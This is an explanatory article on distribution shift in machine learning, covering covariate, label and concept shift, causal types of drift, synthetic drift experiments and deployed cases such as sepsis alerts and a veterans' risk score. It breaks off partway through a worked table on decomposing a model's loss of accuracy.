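# Learning under distribution shift: how machine-learning systems track changing correlations and causal structure

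## What can change when a data distribution shifts?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. In supervised learning, the ordinary case, each training example pairs an input (an email, a chest X-ray, a row of blood values) with an outcome (spam or not, ill or not). An algorithm fits a function to these examples, and the function then predicts the unknown outcomes of new inputs. This works as long as the new cases resemble the old ones, but often they do not. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that a user trains on an office mailbox and then copies to a home computer. The filter may send much of the user's private mail to the spam folder because the office mailbox contained nothing like it.

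Researchers try to detect such changes and adapt models to them. Some also try to build models on relationships that still hold after the change, and causal relationships are the main candidates.

### What ordinary training guarantees

Let X be the input, Y the outcome and P(X, Y) their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two. Standard theory assumes that training examples and later cases all come independently from the same P(X, Y). The *risk* R(h) of a predictor h is its average error over that distribution. Nobody can compute the risk without knowing the distribution, so ordinary training looks for the predictor with the lowest *empirical risk* R̂(h), which is the average error on the m training examples. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

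Low error on past examples promises low error later because of a theorem. In the form that Redko and colleagues give for problems with two classes, the following holds for every predictor h in the chosen family at once, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample:

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{4}{m}\left(V \ln\frac{2em}{V} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

V, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family is by the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, V is 3. With δ = 0.05, the square root is then about 0.12 for 10,000 examples and about 0.014 for a million. As data accumulate, ERM converges on the best predictor in the family.

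The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same P(X, Y). Within that distribution, a model can use any association that lowers the average error, whatever its cause. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients but little from healthy men of the same age, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and exercise. It would have performed very well on held-out samples from the same collection but been nearly useless for real patients.

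### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The first product starts with how common each input is and then gives the chance of each outcome for that input. The second starts with how common each outcome is and then gives the inputs that go with it. The standard definitions follow from changing one factor:

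- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- *Label shift*: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y | X) itself changes.

Suppose clinic A tests patients for a disease and has records of 1,000 of them, half of whom are ill. Of the 500 ill patients, 450 test positive, as do 150 of the 500 healthy ones. So 450 of the 600 patients who test positive are ill (75%), compared with 50 of the 400 who test negative (12.5%). ERM selects the rule that makes the fewest errors on these records, which is to call positives ill and negatives healthy. This rule is right for 800 of the 1,000 patients. Clinic A then passes the rule to clinic B, which also has 1,000 patients.

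Suppose a front desk chooses whom to send to clinic B based only on the test result, and sends 200 people with a positive result and 800 with a negative one. Each result still means the same thing, so this is covariate shift. The prediction rule is right for 150 of the positives and 700 of the negatives. Its accuracy rises to 85% because a larger share of people now have negative results, for which the rule is right more often.

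Now suppose that clinic B serves the general public and only 100 of its 1,000 patients are ill. The test still gives a positive result for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, so this is label shift. There are now 90 true positives and 270 false ones, accuracy falls to 72%, and only a quarter of the patients who test positive are ill. Calling everyone healthy would be 90% accurate but would miss every ill patient.

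Or suppose that the doctors at clinic B use a stricter definition of the disease. The test gives 600 positives and 400 negatives, as in clinic A, but only 240 of the positives count as ill. This is concept shift with P(X) held fixed. Accuracy drops to 59%, but the clinic can't detect the drop from the test results without the diagnoses.

| | Clinic A | B, covariate shift | B, label shift | B, concept shift |
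|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 600 | 200 | 360 | 600 |
| Ill patients | 500 | 250 | 100 | 290 |
| Chance of illness after a positive test | 75% | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| Chance of illness after a negative test | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Share of ill patients who test positive | 90% | 60% | 90% | 83% |
| Accuracy of clinic A's rule | 80% | 85% | 72% | 59% |
| Accuracy of the best rule for that clinic | 80% | 85% | 90% | 71% |

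The categories overlap. Label shift cut the chance of illness after a positive test from 75% to 25%, so it also changed P(Y | X). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explains this effect. Shifts also combine. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers label shift and covariate shift occurring one after the other, partly because critics consider either assumption alone too narrow for common problems.

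Covariate shift did no damage in the example because the input has only two values and the rule is the best one for each. Real models are often too simple to be right everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve roughly follows it where the training inputs lie, but misses it badly once the inputs move elsewhere. Amos Storkey works through this case in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. He argues that a model able to express the true P(Y | X) needs no correction for covariate shift, and that the gains other researchers report from correction come from using models that are too simple.

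New inputs may also fall in regions the training data doesn't cover. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that "the same P(Y | X)" then has no definite meaning. If clinic A never had a patient over 80, its distribution is compatible with any level of risk at that age. Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift pairs new inputs mostly with nearby training inputs and compares the outcomes within each pair.

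### One jump or a continuing stream

Moving from clinic A to clinic B is a single change of *environment*, meaning a setting in which the data come from one distribution. The problem is called *domain adaptation* if data from the new clinic are available, and *domain generalisation* if the model has to be prepared for that clinic without them.

Many systems have no such step. A bank's fraud detector, for example, scores payments one after another, and engineers can update the model as the bank later learns which payments were fraudulent. Each case in such a stream may come from a slightly different distribution. Distribution shift that unfolds over time in a stream is called *drift*. Usage varies, though, and *Shift Happens* (2025) reserves "shift" for sudden jumps and "drift" for slow change.

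Drift can be abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring. In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic changing what people bought. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate for a while, and the new one appears more and more often. In incremental drift, the distribution passes through many intermediate states. If a sensor reads 20 before the change and 30 after it, gradual drift produces a mixture of 20s and 30s with a growing share of 30s, while incremental drift produces readings of 21, 22, 23 and so on. Many authors call both "gradual". The overview *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) separates them, and notes that in gradual drift the first few cases from the new source are easy to mistake for noise. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution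 comes back, as when the weekend pattern of public transport use returns each week.

### Causes, interventions and confounders

None of these definitions mentions causes. Yet whether P(X) can move while P(Y | X) stays put depends a good deal on what causes what, and the usual tool for reasoning about this is the *structural causal model*. It is a set of equations, one for each variable, that give the variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise. Each equation is a *mechanism*. A graph with an arrow from every cause to its effect summarises the equations:

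stained fingers ← smoking → lung cancer

Here smoking depends only on noise, while stained fingers and cancer each depend on smoking and their own noise. For a model that predicts cancer from stained fingers, smoking is a *confounder* because it influences both the input and the outcome, which creates a non-causal correlation between them.

An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others alone. Setting X to a value from outside, written do(X), cuts every arrow that points into X. Suppose that a fifth of adults smoke, that smokers and only smokers have stained fingers, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else get lung cancer. The cancer rate among adults with stained fingers, P(cancer | stained), is then 10%. If someone stained every adult's fingers, the rate, P(cancer | do(stained)), would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, the average for all adults.

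Storkey treats distribution shift as an intervention of this sort on some variable, possibly an unobserved one. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not how smoke affects the lungs, so a model that predicts cancer from smoking habits faces covariate shift. When a model predicts disease from symptoms, the outcome causes the input. An epidemic changes how many people have the disease but not the symptoms it causes, so the result is label shift. A model of P(disease | symptoms) can predict very well before the epidemic and be wrong during it, because that conditional probability is not one of the causal mechanisms. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal model has changed.

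### How the subject grew

Statisticians and economists were the first to encounter this problem, in surveys whose respondents did not represent the population. Storkey credits James Heckman with the first solution to this selection bias, in 1974. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced covariate shift and proposed weighting each training example by how common its input is in the new data relative to the old. Meanwhile, computer scientists working on data streams were building methods to detect changes and replace outdated models; the ones Khan and Sadaoui compare date back to 2003. A workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2006 led to the *Dataset Shift* collection, and in 2007 Shai Ben-David and co-workers published the first rigorous theory of domain adaptation. Work on domain generalisation then removed the need for data from the new environment.

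In *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) complain that subfields such as continual learning, online learning and domain adaptation still use different terms, benchmarks and assumptions. Label shift, for instance, is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift". Researchers who study data streams usually call a change in P(X) "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y | X) "real drift".

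### Why every method needs something to stay fixed

The 2007 theory shows that a predictor's error in a new environment is at most the sum of three terms: its error in the old environment, a distance between the two input distributions, and the average disagreement between the true labels that the two environments attach to the same input. One can estimate the first term from labelled training data and, with a suitable choice of distance, the second from unlabelled data from both environments. Estimating the third requires labels from the new environment, which are often unavailable.

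*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" swap while the pictures stay the same. A classifier that was right 95% of the time is now right 5% of the time, and no number of unlabelled pictures would be enough to detect the change. So no method is guaranteed to work if the distribution can change arbitrarily.

The same problem arises in milder cases. Suppose clinic B reports only that 360 of its 1,000 tests were positive. If ill and healthy people test positive at the same rates as at clinic A (label shift), then 100 patients are ill. If each test result instead carries the same probability of illness as at clinic A (covariate shift), then 0.75 × 360 + 0.125 × 640 = 350 patients are ill. Both answers fit the data exactly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the more general point that, under the conditions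 it studies, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that even when the covariate shift assumption is correct, it does not guarantee successful learning without labels from the new environment. The two input distributions must also be similar, and the chosen family of predictors must contain one that does well in both environments. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, where weighting the training examples towards the new inputs helps greatly in one task and does great harm in the other.

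We can ask less of a model by letting it abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) builds on an approach in which the algorithm looks for classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the new data, and makes no prediction where they disagree. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it would not help with the relabelled cats, because none of those pictures looks unusual.

A method has to assume that something stays fixed when the distribution shifts, and methods differ in what they assume. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) compares three requirements for a model that first condenses its input into a set of features. Each requirement keeps a different distribution the same in every environment: the outcome given the features, the features given the outcome, or the features alone. Each suits a different causal graph. The second suits cases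 where the outcome causes the inputs. If the inputs cause the outcome instead, training with this requirement removes the causal signal and leaves features that predict almost nothing.

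## Why can a correlation change while its causes stay the same?

In a structural causal model, one equation can change while the others stay the same. The correlation between an input and an outcome usually depends on several of these equations, so it can change even when the outcome's own equation has not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* classifies drift into five causal types. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) adds time to the model as a variable. Drift then means that time influences the data, and explaining the drift means finding the intervention that would reverse it.

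### Five types of drift

Suppose an electricity company predicts how much power households use each day. Hot weather makes people run their air conditioners for longer, which takes power. People who stay at home during the day also run the air conditioner for longer, and they use more power for lighting and cooking as well:

temperature → air conditioning → demand

air conditioning ← people at home → demand

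Demand has two direct causes here, air conditioning and the number of people at home. The number of people at home is also a confounder.

- *Exogenous drift* changes the distribution of an observed variable that has no causes in the model. An unusually hot summer is an example.
- *Endogenous drift* changes the equation of a variable that does have causes in the model. If more households buy air conditioners, the same temperature leads to more hours of cooling.
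- *Confounder drift* changes the distribution of a confounder, for example when more people start working from home.
- *Target drift* changes the outcome's own equation. If households switch to efficient air conditioners, an hour of cooling takes less power.
- *Structural drift* adds or removes an arrow. A new electricity tax, for example, may become a cause of demand.

In the table, Y is the outcome and X stands for whichever inputs the prediction model uses.

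| Type of drift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | P(Y \| direct causes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | changes | stays the same | stays the same |
| Endogenous | changes | may change, depending on the inputs | stays the same |
| Confounder | usually changes | may change if the confounder is not an input | stays the same |
| Target | may change if some inputs are effects of Y | changes | changes |
| Structural | may change | may change | changes only if the arrow points to Y |

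Whether endogenous and confounder drift change P(Y | X) depends on the inputs X. If the inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, P(Y | X) stays the same under both. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* lists both as changes in P(Y | X) without this qualification.

### When an upstream mechanism changes

The paper's first proposition concerns endogenous drift. Let P be the distribution before the change and P′ the distribution after it. Suppose that only the equation of some variable Xᵢ has changed, and that Xᵢ is not the outcome. Then

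P(Y | direct causes of Y) = P′(Y | direct causes of Y)

because this conditional distribution depends only on the outcome's own equation and noise. Predictions from a variable a that lies further upstream, among the causes of Xᵢ, have no such protection. They average over the possible values of Xᵢ and weight each value by its probability given a, P(Xᵢ | a). The new equation alters these weights, and sometimes also what a given value of Xᵢ implies about Y.

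Suppose that, for a fixed number of people at home, the average household uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day plus 2 for each hour of air conditioning. It runs the air conditioner for half an hour per degree above 20°C, so at 30°C it runs it for 5 hours and uses 20 kilowatt-hours. Then more households buy air conditioners, and the average rises to 0.8 hours per degree. At 30°C, the average household now runs air conditioning for 8 hours and uses 26 kilowatt-hours. A model that predicts demand from temperature still predicts 20, while a model that uses hours of air conditioning correctly predicts 26.

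The proposition also covers variables downstream of Xᵢ. Predictions from such a variable remain valid if conditioning on it blocks every path between Xᵢ and Y, but they may fail if a path stays open.

A changed mechanism can also make predictions less accurate even if the mechanism doesn't affect the outcome. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, imagine a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. In their model, aspirin has no effect on the cancer, but doctors prescribe it to smokers because they are at risk of heart disease. The data don't include smoking. Patients on aspirin are more likely to smoke, and so more likely to have cancer. At a hospital where doctors also give aspirin to many non-smokers, a prescription is weaker evidence of cancer. P(cancer | aspirin, chest pain) therefore differs between the hospitals even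 if their patients smoke equally and the biology is identical.

Subbaswamy and colleagues test for this by adding a node S to the graph, with an arrow to each mechanism that may differ between environments. A prediction is stable if the outcome is independent of S given the inputs. Here, conditioning on aspirin opens the path

cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S

so the prediction is unstable. Leaving aspirin out doesn't help, because chest pain depends on aspirin and opens the same path.

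### A treatment that appears to start working

The second proposition concerns confounder drift. In one example, the severity of a disease affects both treatment and recovery. Doctors treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Among mild cases, 80% of untreated patients and 90% of treated patients recover. Among severe cases, the figures are 20% and 30%. The treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in both groups.

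At first, half of all patients are severe cases. Later only 2% are, and nothing else changes. For 10,000 patients in each period, the numbers are:

| | 50% severe | 2% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 4,500 severe + 500 mild | 180 severe + 980 mild |
| Treated patients who recover | 1,350 + 450 = 1,800 (36%) | 54 + 882 = 936 (81%) |
| Untreated patients | 500 severe + 4,500 mild | 20 severe + 8,820 mild |
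| Untreated patients who recover | 100 + 3,600 = 3,700 (74%) | 4 + 7,056 = 7,060 (80%) |
| Recovery if doctors treated everyone | 60% | 88.8% |
| Recovery if doctors treated no one | 50% | 78.8% |

In the first period the treatment looks very harmful, with 36% recovery against 74%. In the second it looks slightly helpful. With X for treatment and c for severity, the reason is visible in

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c \mid X)$$

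The first factor is the same in both periods, but the second changes, with severe cases falling from 90% to about 16% of treated patients. According to the proposition, P(Y | X) may change in this way while the effect of the treatment at a given severity, P(Y | do(X), c), stays the same.

A model trained in the first period with treatment as its only input would predict recovery for untreated patients and no recovery for treated ones. It would be right for 69% of patients in that period. In the second period its overall accuracy would rise to 73%, even though it would now be wrong about 81% of treated patients.

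The share of patients who receive treatment also falls, from 50% to 12%, and the share who recover rises from 55% to 80%. Among those who recover, the treated share drops from 33% to 12%. So P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) all change, and neither covariate shift nor label shift describes the data. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) derive this pattern for hidden confounders in general and use it to explain some benchmark results.

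An effect that is stable at each value of a confounder may not be stable at each value of a proxy for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, consider a trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York. If the effect depends on age in the same way in both cities, the doctors can average the effects for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. If the trial recorded language proficiency instead of age, reweighting by proficiency may fail, because people with the same proficiency may be of quite different ages in the two cities and so respond differently to the treatment.

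### What happens to the average effect

To find the effect of treating everyone, we average over all patients rather than over those whom doctors chose to treat:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, c)\,P(c)$$

This quantity depends on how common severe cases are, which is why it rises from 60% to 88.8% in the example. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* concludes that the average treatment effect changes under confounder drift. This conclusion is too strong if the effect is defined in the usual way, as a difference in recovery rates, because that difference is 10 points in both periods.

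The average difference is the mean of the differences within groups, weighted by group size, so it changes only if the effect varies between groups whose shares change (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023, *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*). If the treatment added 20 points in severe cases and 10 in mild ones, the average effect would fall from 15 points to 10.2 as the share of severe cases fell from 50% to 2%.

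Whether an effect changes also depends on how it is measured. In the example, the ratio of the two recovery rates falls from 1.20 to 1.13, although the difference is constant. Colnet and colleagues report the opposite pattern in data on drugs for high blood pressure. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke by 8 percentage points in patients with a moderate initial risk and by 0.6 points in those with a mild one, but in both groups treated patients had 0.6 times the risk of untreated ones. A change in the mix of patients would therefore change the average difference but not the ratio.

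### When nobody has recorded the confounder

Suppose the hospital's records contain treatment and recovery but not severity. Another explanation then fits them equally well. Severity could have never mattered, and the original drug itself could have lowered the recovery rate from 74% to 36%. The manufacturer then replaced it with a better version, general care improved a little, and doctors became more reluctant to prescribe. With suitable rates, this explanation would give the same number of patients in each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery, in both periods.

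The first account is confounder drift. The second includes target drift, because the outcome's equation has changed. The choice between them affects treatment decisions, because treating everyone in the second period would bring recovery to 88.8% under the first account but to about 81% under the second. More records of the same kind would not show which account is correct. As Pearl and Bareinboim point out, two populations can differ in a conditional distribution because the causal influence differs or because the confounding does, and comparing the distributions can't distinguish these explanations.

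One could prefer the first account because it changes only one part of the model. The *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis follows this reasoning and holds that most distribution shifts affect only a few mechanisms, but the records can't confirm that assumption. A randomised trial in the second period would distinguish the two accounts, since they predict different effects. Data from many environments can also help with related problems, such as distinguishing hidden confounding from selection bias, where the way cases enter the sample creates the correlation. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) looks for groups of variables whose mechanisms appear to shift together, and gives conditions under which the pattern separates these two biases. Methods that recover a causal graph from changing data need similar assumptions.

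### The CaDrift experiments

Researchers seldom know which mechanism changed in real data. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of artificial data streams in which the changed mechanism is known. The generator starts from a causal graph, draws values for the variables without causes, and computes every other variable from its causes with a function such as a small neural network. To make successive examples resemble each other, it carries over part of each variable's noise from one example to the next and smooths the values of the variables without causes. At chosen times, it changes a distribution or a function, either suddenly or gradually.

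In their first experiments, Barboza and colleagues ran seven learning methods on eight such streams. A covariate shift in two of the streams caused no visible loss of accuracy. When the researchers changed the mechanisms, accuracy tended to fall and then gradually recover. No method was best on every stream. On the first, an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees that adjusts to drift, averaged 87.8%. TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts from a window of recent labelled examples, averaged 68.8%. Its window held 1,000 examples while the distribution changed every 500, so it was often using outdated data. On the fourth stream, however, TabPFN reached 86.0% and the forest 67.0%.

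The same researchers designed the later experiments in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* to compare the five types. They drew up three graphs and generated streams of 20,000 examples, with one change every 2,000. They switched off the dependence between successive examples and averaged the results over ten streams for each graph and type of drift. Then they tracked three quantities:

- the distance between the current inputs and those at the start of the stream, as an indicator of changes in P(X);
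- the difference between the predictions of two logistic regressions, one fitted to current data and one to data from the start, as an indicator of changes in P(Y | X);
- the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, tested on each example before training on it.

Target drift left the first quantity unchanged, raised the second and usually reduced accuracy. Structural drift had varying effects. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raised the first two quantities and differed mainly in how much they reduced accuracy. These three would be hard to tell apart in practice, although the researchers conclude that each type of drift has a characteristic signature.

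The second quantity rose under exogenous drift even though P(Y | X) was constant by construction. This was probably because logistic regression draws straight boundaries between classes, which were too simple for the irregular classes in these streams, so its best fit changed as the inputs shifted. The model used to measure concept shift can therefore make it appear when P(Y | X) has not changed.

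In the third graph, where some inputs were effects of the outcome, target drift hardly reduced the tree's accuracy under linear mechanisms. The researchers' explanation is that the tree could predict the outcome from its effects, regardless of what had caused the outcome. Accuracy fell sharply when they cut the arrow from the outcome to one of those effects. When they combined target drift with other types of drift, the individual impacts on accuracy largely added up, and accuracy tended to fall further.

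They also tested whether synthetic data could help with a real stream, the ELEC2 electricity market dataset, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. They estimated a causal graph from the first half of the data, fitted a small neural network to each mechanism, and gave three learners up to 10,000 synthetic examples before the test began. When the correct answer arrived immediately after each prediction, average accuracy over the next 500 examples rose from 80.2% to 83.3% for the adaptive random forest, from 80.1% to 85.8% for TabPFN, and from 78.4% to 81.7% for IncA-DES, which chooses among stored classifiers for each case.

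When answers arrived 100 examples late, synthetic data had mixed effects on accuracy over the next 100 examples. IncA-DES rose from 71.8% to 80.8% with 100 synthetic examples but fell to 61.0% with 10,000. The forest gained up to 4.4 points, and TabPFN lost accuracy with every amount. The researchers suspect that the generator reproduced an outdated relationship, which the learners could not correct without recent answers. They did not test a generator without a causal graph, so the results don't show whether the causal structure produced the gains.

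Synthetic streams can show how a learner reacts to a known change, but the generator itself causes some of the results. In one test the researchers altered the mechanisms slightly at every step, and accuracy sometimes rose to nearly 100% because the inputs had moved into a region where almost every example belonged to one class. The imitation of ELEC2 also lacked seasonal patterns that several of the real variables have. Because the researchers choose the graph, the type of drift and its timing, these experiments do not show how often each type occurs in real systems.

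## Which kinds of shift do deployed systems meet?

Most detailed accounts of deployed models come from health care, and many concern the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed patients, hospitals and shops within weeks. They usually record how far performance fell, but few establish whether it was the inputs that had changed or their relationship to the outcome.

### Sepsis alerts in the first wave

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses reported that there were too many.

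Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the complaint against patient and alert counts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain the higher share, but it cannot add alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from new patients or from patients who got worse. P(X) had clearly changed, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so we don't know whether a given score still meant the same risk of sepsis.

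The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A common measure of performance is the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who develops the condition a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original model and between 0.82 and 0.92 for its successor at four health systems.

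Each health system had fine-tuned the successor on its own past patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier design problems, so local data may not explain the whole gain. Even after fine-tuning, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, on a scale of 0 to 100. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

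### A risk score for veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses its Care Assessment Needs score to find patients who are likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. The score comes from a logistic regression that the VA trained on records from 2016, and it covers more than five million veterans. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recomputed the score for every December from 2016 to 2020 and compared it with patients' outcomes by the following March. Their analysis covered 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million people.

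Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,288 more false positives in the last year than in the first. AUROC and overall accuracy stayed stable, so anyone who monitored only those would have missed the decline.

Most of the fall occurred because cases became rarer while the VA kept flagging the top tenth of veterans every year. The proportion of veterans who entered hospital or died dropped from 3.8% in the first year to 3.0% in the last. The flagged group contained about 48% of all cases in both years, so a larger share of the flags were wrong in the last year.

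The reason for the drop in cases is less clear. The distributions of 19 inputs had shifted, mainly those for clinic visits, telehealth, hospital stays and laboratory results, but the average predicted risk was 3.7% at both ends of the period. If the model's equation was right in 2016, the shift in inputs alone should have left the number of cases about the same, so P(Y | X) probably changed as well. Retraining the model on the 2016 records without the shifted inputs did not reduce the decline, which is consistent with such a change. Kolla and colleagues did not measure changes in P(Y | X).

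They found no significant decline between 2016 and 2018 and associate the later decline with the pandemic. The timing only partly fits, because more than half of the later decline already appears in the scores of December 2019, whose 90-day window closed in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals. Better data or new diagnostic criteria could also have lowered the recorded rate.

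### Groceries and banks

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have a product in stock. In mid-March 2020, customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser, eggs and other goods. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61%. Its engineers noticed quickly because the people who collect orders mark every item as found or not found, so the correct answers arrive within hours.

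The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, updated the predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June accuracy was back to about 85%. Instacart later reported that disrupted supply chains and labour shortages had also made stock levels fluctuate faster than the model could track. The same product in the same shop at the same hour was now less likely to be on the shelf, which is concept shift if product, shop and hour were the model's main inputs.

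Banks have published much less. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. The survey did not establish which models were affected or by how much.

### Models followed over time

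Shift in ordinary years may differ from a sudden shock such as the pandemic. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four medical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds.

The study tracks AUROC and calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the patients assigned a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. The calibration slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

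| What the system predicts | AUROC before use | AUROC after six months | Slope before use | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration worsened sooner than the ranking of patients. In the first six months, the first system's AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. The diagnostic system ranked patients almost as well as before, and the small drop in its AUROC is within the margin of error.

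The loss of calibration had little association with changes in patients' demographics and a stronger one with missing and late data. In the first two systems, recent vital signs and laboratory values were more often unavailable when the model ran. A change in how staff record data can cause this even if patients' illnesses stay the same. These correlations come from a single organisation whose systems Kopanitsa does not name, so they are suggestive rather than conclusive.

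Other long-run studies test models on old records instead of tracking the models in use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reviews two of them. In one, models that predict death in hospital were tested on 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland from 2016 to 2018. They remained effective for over a year and then gradually declined. In the other, five models of the risk of heart surgery also got worse on UK data from 2012 to 2019.

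Some models lose accuracy suddenly rather than steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of processor and memory use on 16 series of server data and found no gradual loss of accuracy across all the series. Error rose suddenly in particular weeks when the load fluctuated, and on one machine the load later resembled the training data again.

A more encouraging medical example is an algorithm that detects eye disease in people with diabetes. Clinics in India have used it on more than 600,000 patients. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 and found that the algorithm detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. One sample can't show a trend, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a large decline.

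Vela and co-workers report a much bleaker figure, which is widely cited. They tested 128 combinations of models and datasets and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of them. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this as the share of deployed tools that will fail. The combinations that researchers assemble for a test are not a sample of the tools in use.

### Splitting a loss into its parts

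When a model's accuracy falls, an engineer needs to know whether the model is getting harder inputs or the same inputs now have different outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates these two causes by comparing the old and new populations on the inputs they share.

Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on cases with input x in each. The method also needs a shared distribution of inputs S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. Cai and colleagues make the weight of x proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) say how common x is in each. The rise in error is then

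$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, old to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed }P(Y\mid X)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to new}}$$

where each 𝔼 is an average over the inputs in the distribution named below it. The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes only the outcomes. The outer parts do the reverse.

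Suppose clinic B from the opening example differs from clinic A in two ways at once. The front desk sends it mostly people with negative tests, and its doctors use the stricter definition of the disease.

| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at clinic A | 60% | 40% |
| Share of patients at clinic B | 20% | 80% |
| Share in the shared distribution | 36% | 64% |
| Error of the rule at clinic A | 25% | 12.5% |
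| Error of the rule at clinic B | 60% | 12.5% |

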